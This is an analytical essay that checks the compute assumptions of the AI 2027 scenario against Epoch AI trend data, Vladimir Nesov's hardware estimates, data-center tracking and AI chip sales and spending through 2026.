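The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5x a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x. Hardware costs grew 1.9x a year and power 2.0x. The leader in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of $7 billion, a power draw of about 300 MW and a speed of 2×10^20 FLOP/s in FP16. If the trends hold, the leader in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion, need 9 GW and run at 2×10^22 FLOP/s. Pilz and colleagues think that chip production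 and capital could probably support it, and that power is the main obstacle. Dean forecasts that the leading company will use about 10 GW two and a half years earlier, but that figure covers all of its sites.

On the same trend of 2.5x a year from Colossus, the leading system would average about 0.8M H100e between April 2026 and March 2027. Agent-2's training uses an average of 1.9M H100e, so it would need more than two systems of that size running all year. One such system training a single model for all twelve months at 30% utilization would perform about 8×10^27 FLOP, close to the result of growing training compute 5x a year from Grok 4.

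Construction has since gone somewhat faster than Pilz and colleagues' trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3x a year. Pilz and colleagues' 2025 dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs, so its growth rates are more uncertain than the fitted intervals indicate.

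This trend also doesn't fully account for the growth of training runs. If clusters grow 2.5x a year and runs last 1.4x longer each year, training compute should grow about 3.5x a year, well short of 5x. Using the 2.7x growth rate of company-owned clusters raises the product to 3.8x. The rest has to come from something else, perhaps better utilization or developers giving one run a larger part of a cluster, neither of which can keep rising for long.

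### How long can a run last?

Training runs may already be close to their maximum length. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training their largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and estimated that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It expects runs to stop getting longer when they reach about nine months.

The argument is about opportunity cost. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed release date. Starting later leaves less time to train, but the developer can buy better chips and use better algorithms, which a run that has already started largely misses. If the two together improve at a rate g, a run of length L achieves effective computing proportional to

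L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI takes algorithms to improve 3x a year and chips to give 1.35x more computing per dollar each year. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4 a year, so the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months.

Both inputs are uncertain, especially the first, which could be from 2x to 6x. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the limit is therefore 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend continues, runs will reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

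Agent-2 trains for twelve months, about 50% longer than the eight months the trend would give for March 2027. Agent-1 already trains for eight months, a year before the trend reaches that length. If Agent-2's chips ran for eight months, the total would fall to about 1.3×10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's own May 2025 projection assumed much shorter runs, starting at 100 days and reaching about 130 days in 2027. In 130 days, Agent-2's 1.9M H100e would produce only about 6×10^27 FLOP, which matches the trend figure for training compute.

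The limit is not strict, though. With L = 12 months, the formula still gives 94% of the best possible effective computing. A six-month run also achieves 94%, so a developer has little reason to tie up chips for twice as long. On this reasoning, a year-long run is more likely to be a poor use of chips than impossible.

The formula also treats a run as one job whose methods are fixed on the first day. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can probably add new chips mid-run, and a company that spends most of a year on post-training can change its algorithms between stages. Dean's twelve-month schedule is like this, so the nine-month limit applies more to his pretraining than to the whole schedule. Where the limit holds, developers can keep up the pace only by adding chips faster.

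### The forerunner

Many of these ideas were circulating a year before AI 2027. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI systems could do the work of AI researchers by 2027. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he starts from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and projects growth of half an order of magnitude (about 3.2x) a year. He calls the results back-of-the-envelope calculations. The last column here adds the largest single data centers that Epoch AI has recorded, including the latest and the planned site.

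| Year | Aschenbrenner's cluster (H100e) | Cost | Power | Largest single data center (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 (September 2024) |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 690,000 (March 2026), later 1.5 million |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 3.7 million planned for January 2028 |
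| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | |

He dates GPT-4 to August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it, so his line passes through about 630,000 H100e in March 2026. The largest site actually had 690,000 then, so his prediction of its size has held up well so far. The prediction looks harder to meet in 2028. The line reaches about 5 million H100e that January, but Meta's Hyperion, the largest planned site that Epoch AI names, will have 3.7 million.

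Aschenbrenner's growth rate implies much smaller training runs than those in AI 2027. At 3.2x a year from August 2022, GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP becomes 1.2×10^27 in February 2026 and about 4×10^27 in March 2027, a fifth of Agent-2's. The two forecasts agree closely on the industry as a whole, though. Aschenbrenner thought total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, and Dean projects that total spending on AI data centers will reach $1 trillion in that year. Both also expect chip makers to ship tens of millions of H100e in 2026. AI 2027 also assumes that one company gets a rapidly rising share of that computing power and uses it to train one model for a year.

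### What the trend is worth once developers stop publishing

Extrapolating a trend means assuming that whatever drove it will continue, without identifying the cause. It is still a useful baseline because this trend has survived large changes in how developers build AI. Epoch AI tested its method on past data and found it fairly effective even five years ahead. A forecast of a run three times above the trend needs a specific reason, and Dean's is the leading company's rising share.

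The trend line's reliability depends on its data, which are getting worse. For 2023, Epoch AI counted 70 notable new models but had training compute for only 44. The number with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes most of this to slow reporting and incomplete coverage, but also notes that leading developers now publish fewer details. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit because the data looked incomplete.

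Missing data distorts the trend most when it concerns the largest models, because a few of them determine the trend line. Epoch AI found nearly the same growth rate using the top 5, 10 or 15 models, but all three groups come from the same database, so the comparison does not test for missing models. If a company trains a very large model and never describes it, the trend comes out too low. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own use, so neither Epoch AI's count of notable models nor Kumar and Manning's would have included it.

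Agreement among the forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they would share any systematic error in the underlying estimates. Kumar and Manning use Epoch AI's database and Dean's growth rate. Dean takes his rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI and commented on a draft of its May 2025 projection. Three of the supercomputer study's four authors list Epoch AI as an affiliation.

A long-run fit also responds slowly to change. If the largest runs grew exactly 5x a year for five years and then did not grow at all in the sixth, with models spread evenly over the period, the fitted rate would fall only to about 4.4x, still inside Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x. An unchanged fitted rate of 5x in 2026 is therefore compatible with a year in which the largest runs did not grow.

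## What the data centers of 2025 to 2027 can train

Trend lines depend on what developers publish. Data centers are easier to observe because they need permits and appear in satellite photographs long before they open. Analysts can therefore estimate how large a training run a site would allow before anyone trains a model there. A bottom-up estimate derives computing speed from a site's chips or electrical power, then multiplies it by utilization and time. For OpenAI's largest site in late 2026, this gives about 3×10^27 FLOP in FP16 over three months. Agent-2's total is more than six times that, but most of the difference arises because the two figures count different things.

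### From a building to a number of operations

Nobody can count chips from orbit, so the usual starting point is power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts get there from cooling equipment, which normally stands outside the building or on its roof. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and apply a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products:

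IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. For a Google building in Omaha, the model calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit. In other cases, its results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When the analysts mistook condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI believes that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

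The next step turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

The 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the network. Analysts usually infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying three months earlier. The estimate is much firmer when a company discloses its chip counts, as sometimes happens. SpaceX did so in a stock-market filing for Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of xAI (now SpaceXAI), and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses those counts.

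Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, estimates 800,000 Blackwell dies for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Blackwell is the Nvidia chip generation that includes the B200. Each B200 contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and each die performs 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s in FP8.

- 800,000 dies × 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s = 2×10^21 FLOP/s
- at 40% utilization, 8×10^20 FLOP/s
- over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), 6.2×10^27 FLOP

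Nesov rounds this to 6×10^27. In FP16 it is 3.1×10^27, or about 150 times GPT-4. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the same theoretical speed, 2.02×10^21 FLOP/s in FP8, based on eight buildings with about 50,000 B200s each. The two counts are not fully independent, since both rely partly on what the companies have said about the site.

The total is proportional to utilization and run length. A 90-day run at Abilene performs 2.3×10^27 FLOP in FP16 at 30% utilization and 3.9×10^27 at 50%. A nine-month run, about the longest that Epoch AI expects to be worthwhile, would perform 9.3×10^27 at 40%, still just short of 10^28. As a rule of thumb, a million H100e running for 90 days at 40% utilization perform 3.1×10^27 FLOP in FP16 and 6.2×10^27 in FP8.

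### Nesov's objection and Dean's reply

In April 2025, soon after AI 2027 appeared, Nesov argued that compute would arrive more slowly than its chart suggested. His argument depended on Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell, which Dean expected the leading company to use in 2027.

Nesov thought Rubin would be only about twice as fast as Blackwell in FP16. A Rubin rack, a cabinet of tightly connected chips, holds as many dies as a Blackwell rack, and the dies are already nearly as large as a chip factory can make them. The gain therefore has to come from packing transistors more densely, which gives about 1.4x, and running them faster, which gives perhaps another 1.4x. Nvidia had announced 3.3x in March 2025, but that was for FP8. Dean replied that his own figure was also about 2.0x after adjusting for die size, and that he had never updated the forecast for Nvidia's announcement.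 They agreed on speed per unit of die area, but Dean had also assumed a die 1.2 times as large, which brought his estimate to 6×10^15 FLOP/s per chip. If the die cannot grow, a Rubin chip reaches 5×10^15 FLOP/s.

Nesov expected Rubin 18 to 24 months after Blackwell, which was not yet in wide use. He thought companies would start training on Rubin in late 2026 at the earliest and more probably in 2027, perhaps in the second half. Dean agreed and said his chart had the chips coming into use in early 2027. That is the optimistic end of Nesov's range, and Agent-3 starts training in March 2027.

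Until Rubin arrived, the largest runs would have to use Blackwell. Nesov expected about 1 GW of it at Abilene in 2026 and allowed for as much as 2 GW in one training system. Two gigawatts of Blackwell is about 2.5 million H100e, which gives 10^28 FLOP in FP16 after four months. Dean accepted this ceiling for late 2026 because it matched his early version of Agent-2. His training budget for the first quarter of 2027 adds 6×10^27, so the total by March is about 1.6×10^28, which rounds to the published 2×10^28.

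Nesov also argued that companies had a reason to buy ordinary Rubin sparingly and wait, because Nvidia planned to sell Rubin Ultra a year later, with twice as many dies in each chip and twice as many chips in each rack. He thought it very unlikely that any model of late 2027 would exceed a range of 1×10^28 to 4×10^28 in FP16, which would take 1 to 4 GW of Rubin, and he found 4 GW "a bit sudden". In a related discussion, he estimated that 5×10^28 would require 30,000 Rubin racks for one customer by early 2027, using about 5 GW and costing about $150 billion, which he called borderline implausible.

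Dean conceded that he had written the forecast before he knew about Rubin Ultra, but added that by 2027 the scenario's events start to affect the numbers, because automated research creates urgent demand for computing to run experiments and for chips specialized for running AI systems. The two men described the same chips and nearly the same totals through 2026, but Dean's answer for 2027 assumes that the AI progress in the scenario has happened.

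Despite his objections, Nesov found the forecast's compute about right for Agent-2 and Agent-4, using the highest estimates. He found that compute would fall short for some months between the two while companies built the next data centers.

The 2 GW site has not been built. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft has since arranged to use the 900 MW site next door. The largest data center in the world had 1.2 GW of IT power in late 2026. Blackwell did remain the main chip of 2026, as Nesov expected. Epoch AI identifies Blackwell chips at Abilene, Colossus 2 and Microsoft's Wisconsin site.

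A company could still reach 2 GW by training one model at several sites. Each site would compute adjustments to the model's parameters, and the sites would have to exchange and average them every few seconds. Later in 2025 Nesov worked through an example of a 2028 model trained on 2 GW of Rubin chips, with 80 terabytes of adjustments to exchange every 2.7 seconds. That takes 240 terabits per second, or 500 to 2,000 if the adjustments need higher precision. A pair of optical fibers carries 30 to 70 terabits per second, so the link needs between 4 and 70 pairs, and cables over land hold hundreds of pairs. The link is therefore physically feasible, though a company without its own network may struggle to secure the fibers on short notice.

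But he took what companies were building as evidence that no one planned enormous training runs, except possibly for reinforcement learning, which needs far less bandwidth between sites. A single large site lets its owner use any training method, so a company planning such runs should want one, and none was building one at 5 GW. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Epoch AI lists Microsoft's Wisconsin site under a project called "Microsoft AI WAN" (wide-area network), so Microsoft at least seems to intend its sites to work together.

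### Nesov's figures for 2026 to 2028

In 2026 Nesov published a longer series that assumes three months of pretraining at 40% utilization. He counts in FP8 from 2024 on because Nvidia designed Rubin to favor that format. The last column converts his figures to FP16.

| Models of | Chips | Power | Pretraining run, FP8 | Pretraining run, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,000–25,000 A100s | 20 MW | | 2.1×10^25 |
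| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 50 MW | 2×10^26 | 1×10^26 |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 150 MW | 6×10^26 | 3×10^26 |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 | 300 MW | 1.3×10^27 | 6.5×10^26 |
| 2027 | about 800,000 Blackwell dies | 1 GW | 6×10^27 | 3×10^27 |
| 2028 | Blackwell | 3 GW | 2×10^28 | 1×10^28 |

Each row describes the chips in place around the end of the previous year, since a company has to pretrain a model before finishing and releasing it. The 300 MW for 2026 models is therefore a guess about late 2025, when Nesov thinks a leading AI company had 1 to 2 GW in total. He puts that total at 3 to 4 GW a year later and 10 GW at the end of 2027, so one pretraining run would use about a sixth to a third of the company's computing capacity.

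In FP16 the series grows about 3.4x a year from 2023 to 2028, well below Epoch AI's long-run trend of 5x. The series is also lower than Nesov allowed for in April 2025, when his ceiling for late 2026 was 10^28 in FP16. He now expects 3×10^27 for 2027 models, because he assumes 1 GW instead of 2 and a three-month run. For 2028 models he expects 10^28, the bottom of his earlier range.

Two other limits explain why a company might train a smaller model than its data center allows. The first is a shortage of data. At six operations per parameter per token, a run of 6×10^27 FLOP can train 2.9 trillion active parameters on 350 trillion tokens, which Nesov considers the best balance at that size. He assumes that only about 200 trillion unique tokens exist, so the developer would have to make the model larger and repeat some of the data, and both use compute less efficiently. The 2028 run would need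 4.5 times as many tokens as he assumes exist. With enough data, that run would be worth about 30 times the 2026 run, because it has 15 times the FLOP and a model design about twice as efficient. Nesov guesses that the shortage reduces this to about 20 times. A company with a great deal of video or users' code might have more data than he assumes.

The other limit is the hardware that serves customers. To answer quickly, a system has to read the model's parameters from memory many times a second, which limits how many racks the model can occupy. Nesov calculates that a model with 2×10^26 FLOP of pretraining, the size he gives for 2024, should have had about 4.2 trillion total parameters, but that year's servers could run only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion at a good speed. Developers with enough chips to train larger models therefore had a reason not to. The limit had eased by 2026, when newer racks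 could hold at least 20 trillion parameters and the best size for the year's largest run was about 10 trillion.

### The sites in late 2026

Epoch AI's tracking is a check on whether the 1 GW in Nesov's series exists. In December 2025 Lee found that the largest site, Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta, could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At 2.1×10^25 FLOP each, that is 4.8×10^26 FLOP a month and 1.4×10^27 in three months, counted in FP16. The site had about 370,000 H100e at the time, so his count implies a utilization near 50%. At 40%, the three-month total would be 1.1×10^27 FLOP.

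Lee expected a second Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, to manage more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. Converted the same way, that is 4.7×10^27 FLOP a month and 1.4×10^28 in three months, more than two-thirds of Agent-2's total. This projection has not held. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) had the fourth building opening in late 2027, but Microsoft has since redesigned the second part of the site to hold nine buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now dates them to May 2028, assuming construction takes two years after the ground is cleared. Until then the site will have two buildings and 889,000 H100e, enough at Lee's rate for about 55 runs a month at the end of 2027, a quarter of what he expected.

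The first building at Abilene opened in September 2025 and the second in December, for a combined 255,000 H100e. Two more followed around May 2026. In September Oracle, which owns the chips, said it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started operating around November 1, which brings the site to 1,019,000 H100e and 824 MW. Epoch AI got this unconfirmed date by comparing photographs of the eighth building with earlier photographs of the third, but its dates for the third building would put the eighth nearer the end of November.

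Colossus 2 has grown fastest. Lee expected it to more than double Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026, and it reached four times that. It had 1,112,000 H100e in August, and a later edition of Epoch AI's database gives 1,475,000. A third building should bring it to 1,824,000 in February 2027. The table applies the same 90 days and 40% utilization to each site.

| Site | Date | H100e | 90 days, FP8 | 90 days, FP16 |
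|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | October 2025 | 370,000 | 2.3×10^27 | 1.1×10^27 |
| Abilene | December 2025 | 255,000 | 1.6×10^27 | 8×10^26 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | April 2026 | 446,000 | 2.7×10^27 | 1.4×10^27 |
| Abilene | September 2026 | 764,000 | 4.7×10^27 | 2.4×10^27 |
| Abilene | November 2026, estimated | 1,019,000 | 6.3×10^27 | 3.1×10^27 |
| Colossus 2 | late 2026 | 1,475,000 | 9.1×10^27 | 4.5×10^27 |
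| Fairwater Wisconsin | February 2027, planned | 889,000 | 5.5×10^27 | 2.7×10^27 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2027, planned | 1,824,000 | 1.1×10^28 | 5.6×10^27 |

Nesov's figure of 6×10^27 for 2027 models matches Abilene's in November 2026 and is below Colossus 2's. No site in the table reaches 10^28 in FP16 within 90 days. Epoch AI's June 2026 projections had a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, growing to 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, too late for a model released that year. OpenAI's next Texas site is 20 km from Abilene, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* showed no power online there in July 2026.

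The table's last column halves the FP8 figure, which works for Blackwell but will not work for Rubin. By Nesov's figures, a Rubin chip performs about 17.5×10^15 FLOP/s in FP8 and 4×10^15 in FP16, a ratio of 4.4. Dean's forecast of 6×10^15 in FP16 was thus 50% too high, though the chip beats his forecast in FP8. Epoch AI defines H100e by FP8 speed, so its totals for the 2028 sites will overstate their compute in any comparison with GPT-4. The nine new buildings in Wisconsin should provide about twice as many H100e per megawatt as the first two, which suggests they will use Rubin or a similar chip. If so, the whole site would perform about 2.8×10^28 FLOP in FP8 over 90 days but only about 8×10^27 in FP16.

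### AI 2027 on the same terms

To make Nesov's and Dean's figures comparable, the table converts FP8 to FP16 and narrows Dean's company-wide training totals first to pretraining, then to a single run. The third row assumes that the largest run uses half of the year's pretraining compute, as in 2024.

| FP16 FLOP | Agent-1, done by February 2026 | Agent-2, done by March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's total | 4×10^27 | 2×10^28 |
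| Pretraining only | 2×10^27 | 6.4×10^27 |
| Largest single pretraining run | 1×10^27 | 3.2×10^27 |
| Nesov's run, models of the same year | 6.5×10^26 | 3×10^27 |
| Largest site OpenAI uses, 90 days | 1.1×10^27 (Atlanta, October 2025) | 3.1×10^27 (Abilene, November 2026) |

Agent-1's total is 6.2 times Nesov's run for 2026. Differences in definition account for a factor of 4, leaving a factor of about 1.5. Nesov's series grows by that much in three or four months at its rate between 2026 and 2027. Agent-2's total is 6.7 times his run for 2027. Differences in definition account for nearly all of that, and the two pretraining runs are almost the same size.

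Agent-2 would still be delayed. Its training period begins in April 2026, when Abilene had a quarter of its chips. A 90-day pretraining run that began then would end around the start of July, while one that waited for the whole site would end in late January 2027. Dean does not say when in 2026 the pretraining takes place, so the delay could be about one to seven months.

The delays depend a good deal on the assumption about the largest run. If OpenBrain put its whole pretraining budget into one model, Agent-1 would be three times the size of Nesov's run and Agent-2 about twice the size. The delay would be about nine months for Agent-1 and seven or eight months for Agent-2.

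Nesov's 2×10^28 run for models of 2028 is 10^28 in FP16, and all of it is pretraining. That makes it three times the size of Agent-2's largest pretraining run, and larger than anything AI 2027 has its company pretrain in 2027. Comparing the published numbers directly gives a different answer, because Dean's forecast also has 2×10^28, but for March 2027, so Nesov's looks like the same run a year late.

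Leaving out post-training makes the comparison fair, but it does not show that a company had the chips for post-training. Adding up sites gives a rough test. Epoch AI lists five operating data centers that OpenAI uses, three of them shared with Microsoft. By Epoch's dates, these sites averaged about 650,000 H100e during Agent-1's training period and will average about 2.2 million during Agent-2's. With Dean's inputs, training Agent-1 takes 648,000 H100e and training Agent-2 takes 1.9 million. The sites have enough capacity, but training at Dean's scale would use all or most of it for the whole period, including Microsoft's share, and leave little for customers or experiments.

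Dean assumes that the company in his forecast has about two and a half times as much computing as this. Data on the five sites can't rule that out, because Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing, with a range of 30% to 78%, and OpenAI may well rent chips at sites the database doesn't include.

### A site is not a run

All of these figures describe what a data center could do if its owner used every chip to train one model. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that companies run many jobs at once and divide sites among users, so a whole site might not be devoted to a single training run. The buildings may also lack a shared network fast enough for one run, since Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center whether or not a network connects them.

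The method also assumes that the hardware runs without interruption. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. Utilization of 40% leaves some room for that, but a run that loses weeks to faults will fall short of the calculated total.

An estimate based on a company's largest site can also be too low. By connecting several sites, or spreading reinforcement learning over many of them, the company can train a model with more compute than that site could supply in the same time.

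Ownership is the hardest factor to account for, because the arrangements between data center owners and AI companies are often secret. SpaceXAI, the coding-software company Cursor and, since June 2026, Anthropic all use Colossus 2, the largest data center in the world. Epoch AI does not give their shares. If each had a third, each could do a 90-day training run of about 1.5×10^27 FLOP in FP16, half of what OpenAI could do at Abilene.

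## Chip sales and company disclosures against the assumed growth in computing

The first two steps in Dean's forecast have held so far. At the end of 2025 the world had about as many AI chips as he predicted, and OpenAI was using about the share of them that he gave the leading company. Chip sales and spending have since exceeded his figures. But computing has required more money and electricity than he expected, and most of the capacity his forecast requires for late 2027 is still only contracted or planned.

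### The world's stock

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so analysts infer the numbers from revenue, prices and executives' comments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The Nvidia estimates are the most certain, because the company has disclosed its total sales of two chip generations. Amazon's large data centers give only a minimum for its sales, and the other evidence is indirect, so its estimates are the least certain. Most of the estimates have a 90% interval of about 1.5x in either direction.

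According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20M H100e by the end of 2025. Dean forecast 18M. Most of the gap arises because Dean removes chips from his total after about four years and Epoch AI never does. Without counting retirements, his production figures also add up to 20M. Epoch AI notes that its total leaves out the chips Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but those are few.

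Dean and Epoch AI count H100 equivalents (H100e) differently. Dean uses speed times bit length, while Epoch AI uses only peak 8-bit speed. For most chips both methods give the same ratio, about 2.5 for a B200, so the choice hardly affects the totals for 2025. It will matter more as Rubin sales grow, because at the speeds Nesov gives, a Rubin chip is worth 8.8 H100e in FP8 but only 4 in FP16.

Installation time causes a larger discrepancy. Epoch AI counts chips that are ready to install, and a data center needs time to get them running. About 16M H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if that takes one quarter, or 12M if it takes two. Dean counts a year's production as available in the same year, so his 18M is between 13% and 50% more than companies could use then.

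Dean's forecast reached nearly the right total because it started too high and then grew too slowly, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. That implies a stock of about 7M H100e at the end of 2024, compared with Dean's 8.5M, and about 13M of new chips in 2025, compared with his 11M.

If the faster growth continues, these differences will stop cancelling out in 2026. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts the five makers' shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5M H100e, with 65.5% from Nvidia and 22% from Google. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Extending that rate through 2026 gives 33M H100e of new chips and a total of about 53M at the end of the year. Epoch also estimates that total capacity grows 2.6x in a year, which would raise it from 20M to 52M. Dean's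 figure is 40M, or 45M before subtracting retired chips.

Shipments of Google's chips provide a check on the extrapolation. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2M H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If Google's share of the market was still 22%, the industry shipped about 9M that quarter, which matches the extrapolation. The check is rough because Broadcom's shipments had doubled since the previous quarter and Google's share has probably changed. In May, Epoch AI thought that spending plans suggested growth of 2x to 3x for the year, or 40M to 60M. Dean's 40M is at the bottom of that range.

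### OpenAI's share

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity. It finished 2023 with 0.2 GW, tripled that to 0.6 GW during 2024, and had 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures to chips by assuming that OpenAI, which rents mostly Nvidia hardware on long contracts, added chips in the same mix that Nvidia sold a few months earlier. On that assumption, OpenAI had roughly three H100-class chips for every two Blackwells by late 2025. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 W, while a Blackwell GPU needs about 2,090 W but does the work of 2.53 H100s. The mix therefore provides 945 H100-equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, so 1,900 MW supports about 1.8M H100e.

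The full model also includes older chips and accounts for uncertainties such as a 10% chance that the 1.9 GW includes cooling. Its median is 1.74M H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25M to 2.19M. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64M, with a range of 1.14M to 2.41M. The two methods share few inputs, so their agreement supports the estimate.

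Dean's inputs for Agent-1 give the leading company 9% of 18M H100e, or an average of 1.62M, from July 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI passed that level near the end of the period. At the midpoint, in early November, it had about 1.35M if it grew at a steady rate through 2025, which is 16% below Dean's figure and well within the uncertainty.

Epoch AI's estimate excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, which could raise the estimate by up to 25%. Leaving them out suits the comparison because Dean worked from OpenAI's own computing bills.

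Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for four other developers. The last two columns show each median as a share of the 20M H100e that chip makers had sold and of the 16M that were probably running.

| Developer, December 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share of chips sold | Share of chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25M–2.19M | 8.7% | 10.9% |
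| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01M–2.55M | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84M–1.72M | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61M–1.64M | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62M | 0.55M–0.70M | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Total | 6.1M | | 31% | 38% |

Dean's stock counts chips produced, so his 9% is best compared with the column for chips sold. OpenAI's figure in that column is almost the same, at 8.7%, with a range of about 6% to 11%.

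The ranges are wide enough that OpenAI may not have been the leader. Google owned about 5M H100e, a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of Google's running chips, because Google rents many to cloud customers and uses others for products such as recommendation systems. If Google moved as many of its chips to advanced AI as Dean expects, DeepMind would become the leader.

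Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity starts from a guess by Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. However, Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google or growth late in the year could explain part of the difference, and Epoch AI widens its range accordingly.

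Dean's forecast for xAI has been the least accurate. His figures gave the company about 1.5M H100e at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates it had 0.6M. xAI has since added capacity quickly, but it now rents some of it to Anthropic and Google, whereas Dean assumed it would use everything it owned.

### Room for the share to grow

Epoch AI's main finding in May was that the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's AI computing. With the later medians and a two-quarter installation delay, their share would be 51%. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running open models, and uses such as recommendation systems, image generation and biology.

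OpenAI's recent growth supports Dean's assumption that one company's share of the world's computing can rise quickly. A developer that used most of the world's chips could grow no faster than chip production, but OpenAI can still outbid other users. Its computing grew about 4x in 2024 and again in 2025, when the world's stock tripled. If those rates continued, its share would rise by a third each year, from 8.7% to about 15% at the end of 2027. Dean assumes it will rise by half each year, to between 15% and 20%.

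AI companies have limited room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's computing, though. Epoch AI works through a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing and grow by 4x a year while the world total grows by 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the world builds chips. Dean's forecast uses up this room sooner, with OpenAI, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together holding 54% by the end of 2027, before counting Anthropic.

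### What the leading companies spend and how much power they use

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. Dean's two tables give $30 billion and $40 billion for 2026, so Brockman's figure is 25% to 67% higher. Dean's figures for 2025, $12.5 billion and $16 billion, were also below the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent.

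Spending $50 billion would not necessarily give OpenAI more computing than the forecast assumes. Dean expects the leading company to use an average of 4M H100e in 2026, at $7,500 to $10,000 each for the year. In 2025 OpenAI used an average of about 0.9M and paid roughly $18,000 for each. That price would have to fall about 30% for $50 billion to cover 4M. Newer chips lower the price per H100e, but the rental price of a given chip had risen about 30% in 2026 by May, according to Epoch AI.

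Electricity is a better guide to how much computing a company has. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026. If everything OpenAI adds this year is Blackwell hardware, it would have 5.5M to 6.7M H100e by then. If that growth continues into early 2027, OpenAI would average 4.4M to 5.2M over Agent-2's training period, April 2026 to March 2027. Dean's inputs imply that Agent-2 requires an average of 5.3M, so on these forecasts the leading company would be 3% to 18% short. That is close for a forecast Dean made when OpenAI had about 0.5M.

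OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, and Dean forecasts 10 GW for that December. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example, which would require power to grow 2.5x a year for two years, somewhat slower than the 3x a year of 2024 and 2025. If chips also do 1.26x more work per watt each year, a trend Dean uses, 12 GW would support about 17M H100e, within his range of 15M to 20M. Under the same assumption, 10 GW would support just under 15M.

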